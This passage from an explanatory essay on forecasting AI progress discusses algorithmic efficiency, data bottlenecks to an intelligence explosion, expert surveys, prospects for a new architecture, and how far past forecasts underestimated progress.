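| 1.5-fold | None | 2.0-fold | 3.0-fold | 6.3 |
| 1.5-fold | Half | 1.57-fold | 2.3-fold | 8.1 |
| 1.5-fold | All | 1.22-fold | 1.8-fold | 11.4 |

The numbers are invented, but the gap between the second row and the last shows why it matters whether efficiency gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains up to 2023 to scale-dependent changes, which would put the world nearer the last row, while Davidson thinks the effect on recent measurements is small. Even in the last row, progress slows but does not stop. All four rows assume that research effort keeps growing as before, but AI that speeds up research could offset part of the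 slowdown.

### Whether data will slow progress

In Epoch AI's 2024 projection, the range for data is the widest because nobody knows how useful images, video and synthetic text will be. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words. According to *AI in 2030*, training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year, and high-quality human text is becoming scarce. Reinforcement learning may let compute keep growing with much less new human text, because the model generates most of its own training material.

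Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data will slow AI-driven progress without stopping it. In its scenario, AI becomes as good as people at AI research, designs a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and then uses it to learn other jobs. To supply the data for this last step, Forethought estimates that 1,000 people per job could wear cameras and record their screens, producing about 300 years of experience in four months.

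Skeptics doubt that an algorithm developed on digital tasks would work in the physical world. Forethought replies that trained networks transfer poorly between tasks but learning methods transfer well. For example, a network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both. The transformer was designed for text and also works for images and sound. This is a good argument that learning methods transfer, but it doesn't show that AI will quickly find a much better method.

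Forethought expects two delays. Companies now improve their data partly by paying experts to demonstrate their work, which no longer helps once models are better than the experts. Models are also trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote about the transformer, and none of these would exist for a replacement. AI systems that do research might therefore become less capable just after inventing a better architecture, until they had produced enough material about it. This is also a new form of lock-in, since the more research AI does, the more a lab loses by leaving the architecture its AI was trained on most.

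Forethought assumes that both delays lengthen each stage by roughly the same proportion. If three successive steps would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months, they might instead take 18, 12 and 7.5 months, and progress would still accelerate. But Forethought concedes that the first stage, automating AI research, could take much longer if skills learned by reinforcement learning transfer poorly and companies have to create data for each part of the work.

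The skeptics in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* focus on this first stage. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that the data on many research skills doesn't exist yet, because people hold much of the knowledge in their heads and some of it depends on studies nobody has done. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, the first attempts to use the recordings would fail, and that such delays would add up to years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds reinforcement learning tasks for several leading labs, says a shortage of top experts limits how fast it can work.

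McIntyre's evidence is first-hand, but it concerns current methods, which Forethought expects AI to replace. AI trained with current methods would have to develop the replacements, so a shortage of research data now would delay them and the progress that follows. Labs already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. If models still need new expert-made tasks for each research skill after another year or two of this spending, that would support Reed's view.

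### What the surveys asked

Surveys of experts rarely separate deep learning from the transformer. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, as part of its presidential panel on the future of AI research. Seventy-six percent said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence.

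LeCun, Tworek and Chollet could all have answered "unlikely," although only Chollet's remedy lies outside deep learning. So could a respondent who thought that transformers needed only better reinforcement learning, since the question is about scaling. The result suggests that most respondents expected something new to be necessary, but it doesn't show what. It would be much more informative to ask separately whether any neural network trained by gradient descent could get there, and whether a transformer could.

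Experts' predicted dates also deserve caution. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

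### Forecasts of another architecture

In a 2026 talk, Sam Altman bet that "there is another new architecture to find" and that it will be "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs." Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, reads this as an admission that scaling won't lead to general intelligence. But in the passage Marcus quotes, which has gaps, Altman predicts only that a better architecture exists. Altman didn't claim to have found it, and he suggested using AI to look for it.

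Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the change from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain in effective compute at the scale of 2023 models. That equals about 2.8 years of ordinary progress if effective compute is growing eightfold a year, and nearly ten years if it is growing only 1.8-fold. A new architecture with a similar gain would therefore matter most if other sources of progress had slowed.

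Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI thinks many advances in pretraining could arrive together as soon as 2027. He compares deep learning to mathematics, where OpenAI gave its models open problems for more than a year and then saw one solution after another once a new model passed a certain level. He argues that deep learning could change as suddenly, because its researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. If these advances raised yearly efficiency growth from twofold to fourfold, effective compute would grow sixfold a year even if physical compute grew only 1.5-fold, provided the new gains didn't depend on scale.

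The analogy has a weakness, which Pachocki partly acknowledges. Checking a proof takes little compute, but researchers have to test a pretraining idea by training models, and an idea that helps only at large scale needs expensive runs. Reed expects automated researchers to be worse at new paradigms. Pachocki says only that the avalanche is conceivable, and it could consist of better data or optimizers with no new architecture. His date is much earlier than the Lindy's law estimate for an advance as large as the transformer, though that estimate was very uncertain.

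Outsiders might not notice a change of architecture right away. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the delay before GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra began to answer grew with the square of the input length, as expected with full attention. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, it grew almost linearly. Anthropic may be using a kind of attention that needs less computation, though clever engineering could also explain the difference.

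### How good the forecasts have been

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

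| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
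| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still too low, which he attributes to two mistakes. He expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow partway back to the old trend, but it didn't. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise on this kind of curve, where going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent.

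Other checks of past forecasts are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected a top score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7, though they underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. The scenario *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive forecasts, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, put actual progress at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, and later at about 75 percent. Todd also thinks his revenue forecast may turn out too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The biggest underestimates were in mathematics and programming, where answers are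 easy to check.

Extrapolating from benchmarks covers only tasks on which scores have already started to rise, so it can miss abilities that emerge later. In September 2025, *AI in 2030* gave the example of proving a substantial new theorem without help, a task on which scaling had brought little improvement so far. AI was proving such theorems within about a year. Extrapolation could also miss failures, since a benchmark trend can't reveal a skill that never starts to improve.

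Forecasters can be right about the cause of progress and still get the date wrong. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report estimated how much compute general intelligence would need and when companies could afford it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, she was right that compute would drive progress, but her median date, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late. Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90 percent confident would contain the answer. On a question about competitive programming, their ranges were so narrow that at most half of the readers could be right.

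Todd's results are a good reason to take fast progress seriously and to doubt anyone who is sure that a stall is close. They are much weaker evidence about 2028 or 2030. Eighteen months of forecasts amount to something like one test, because a single burst of progress made most of them wrong. Training compute may also grow more slowly after 2027, so people who underestimated progress and now extend the recent trend could overestimate it. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect slower growth in compute and in the number of human researchers to reduce the pace, before counting any help from AI. At 65 percent of the pace they originally forecast, and without adjusting for that slowdown, their scenario's step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, when limits on run length and chips would also begin to take effect.
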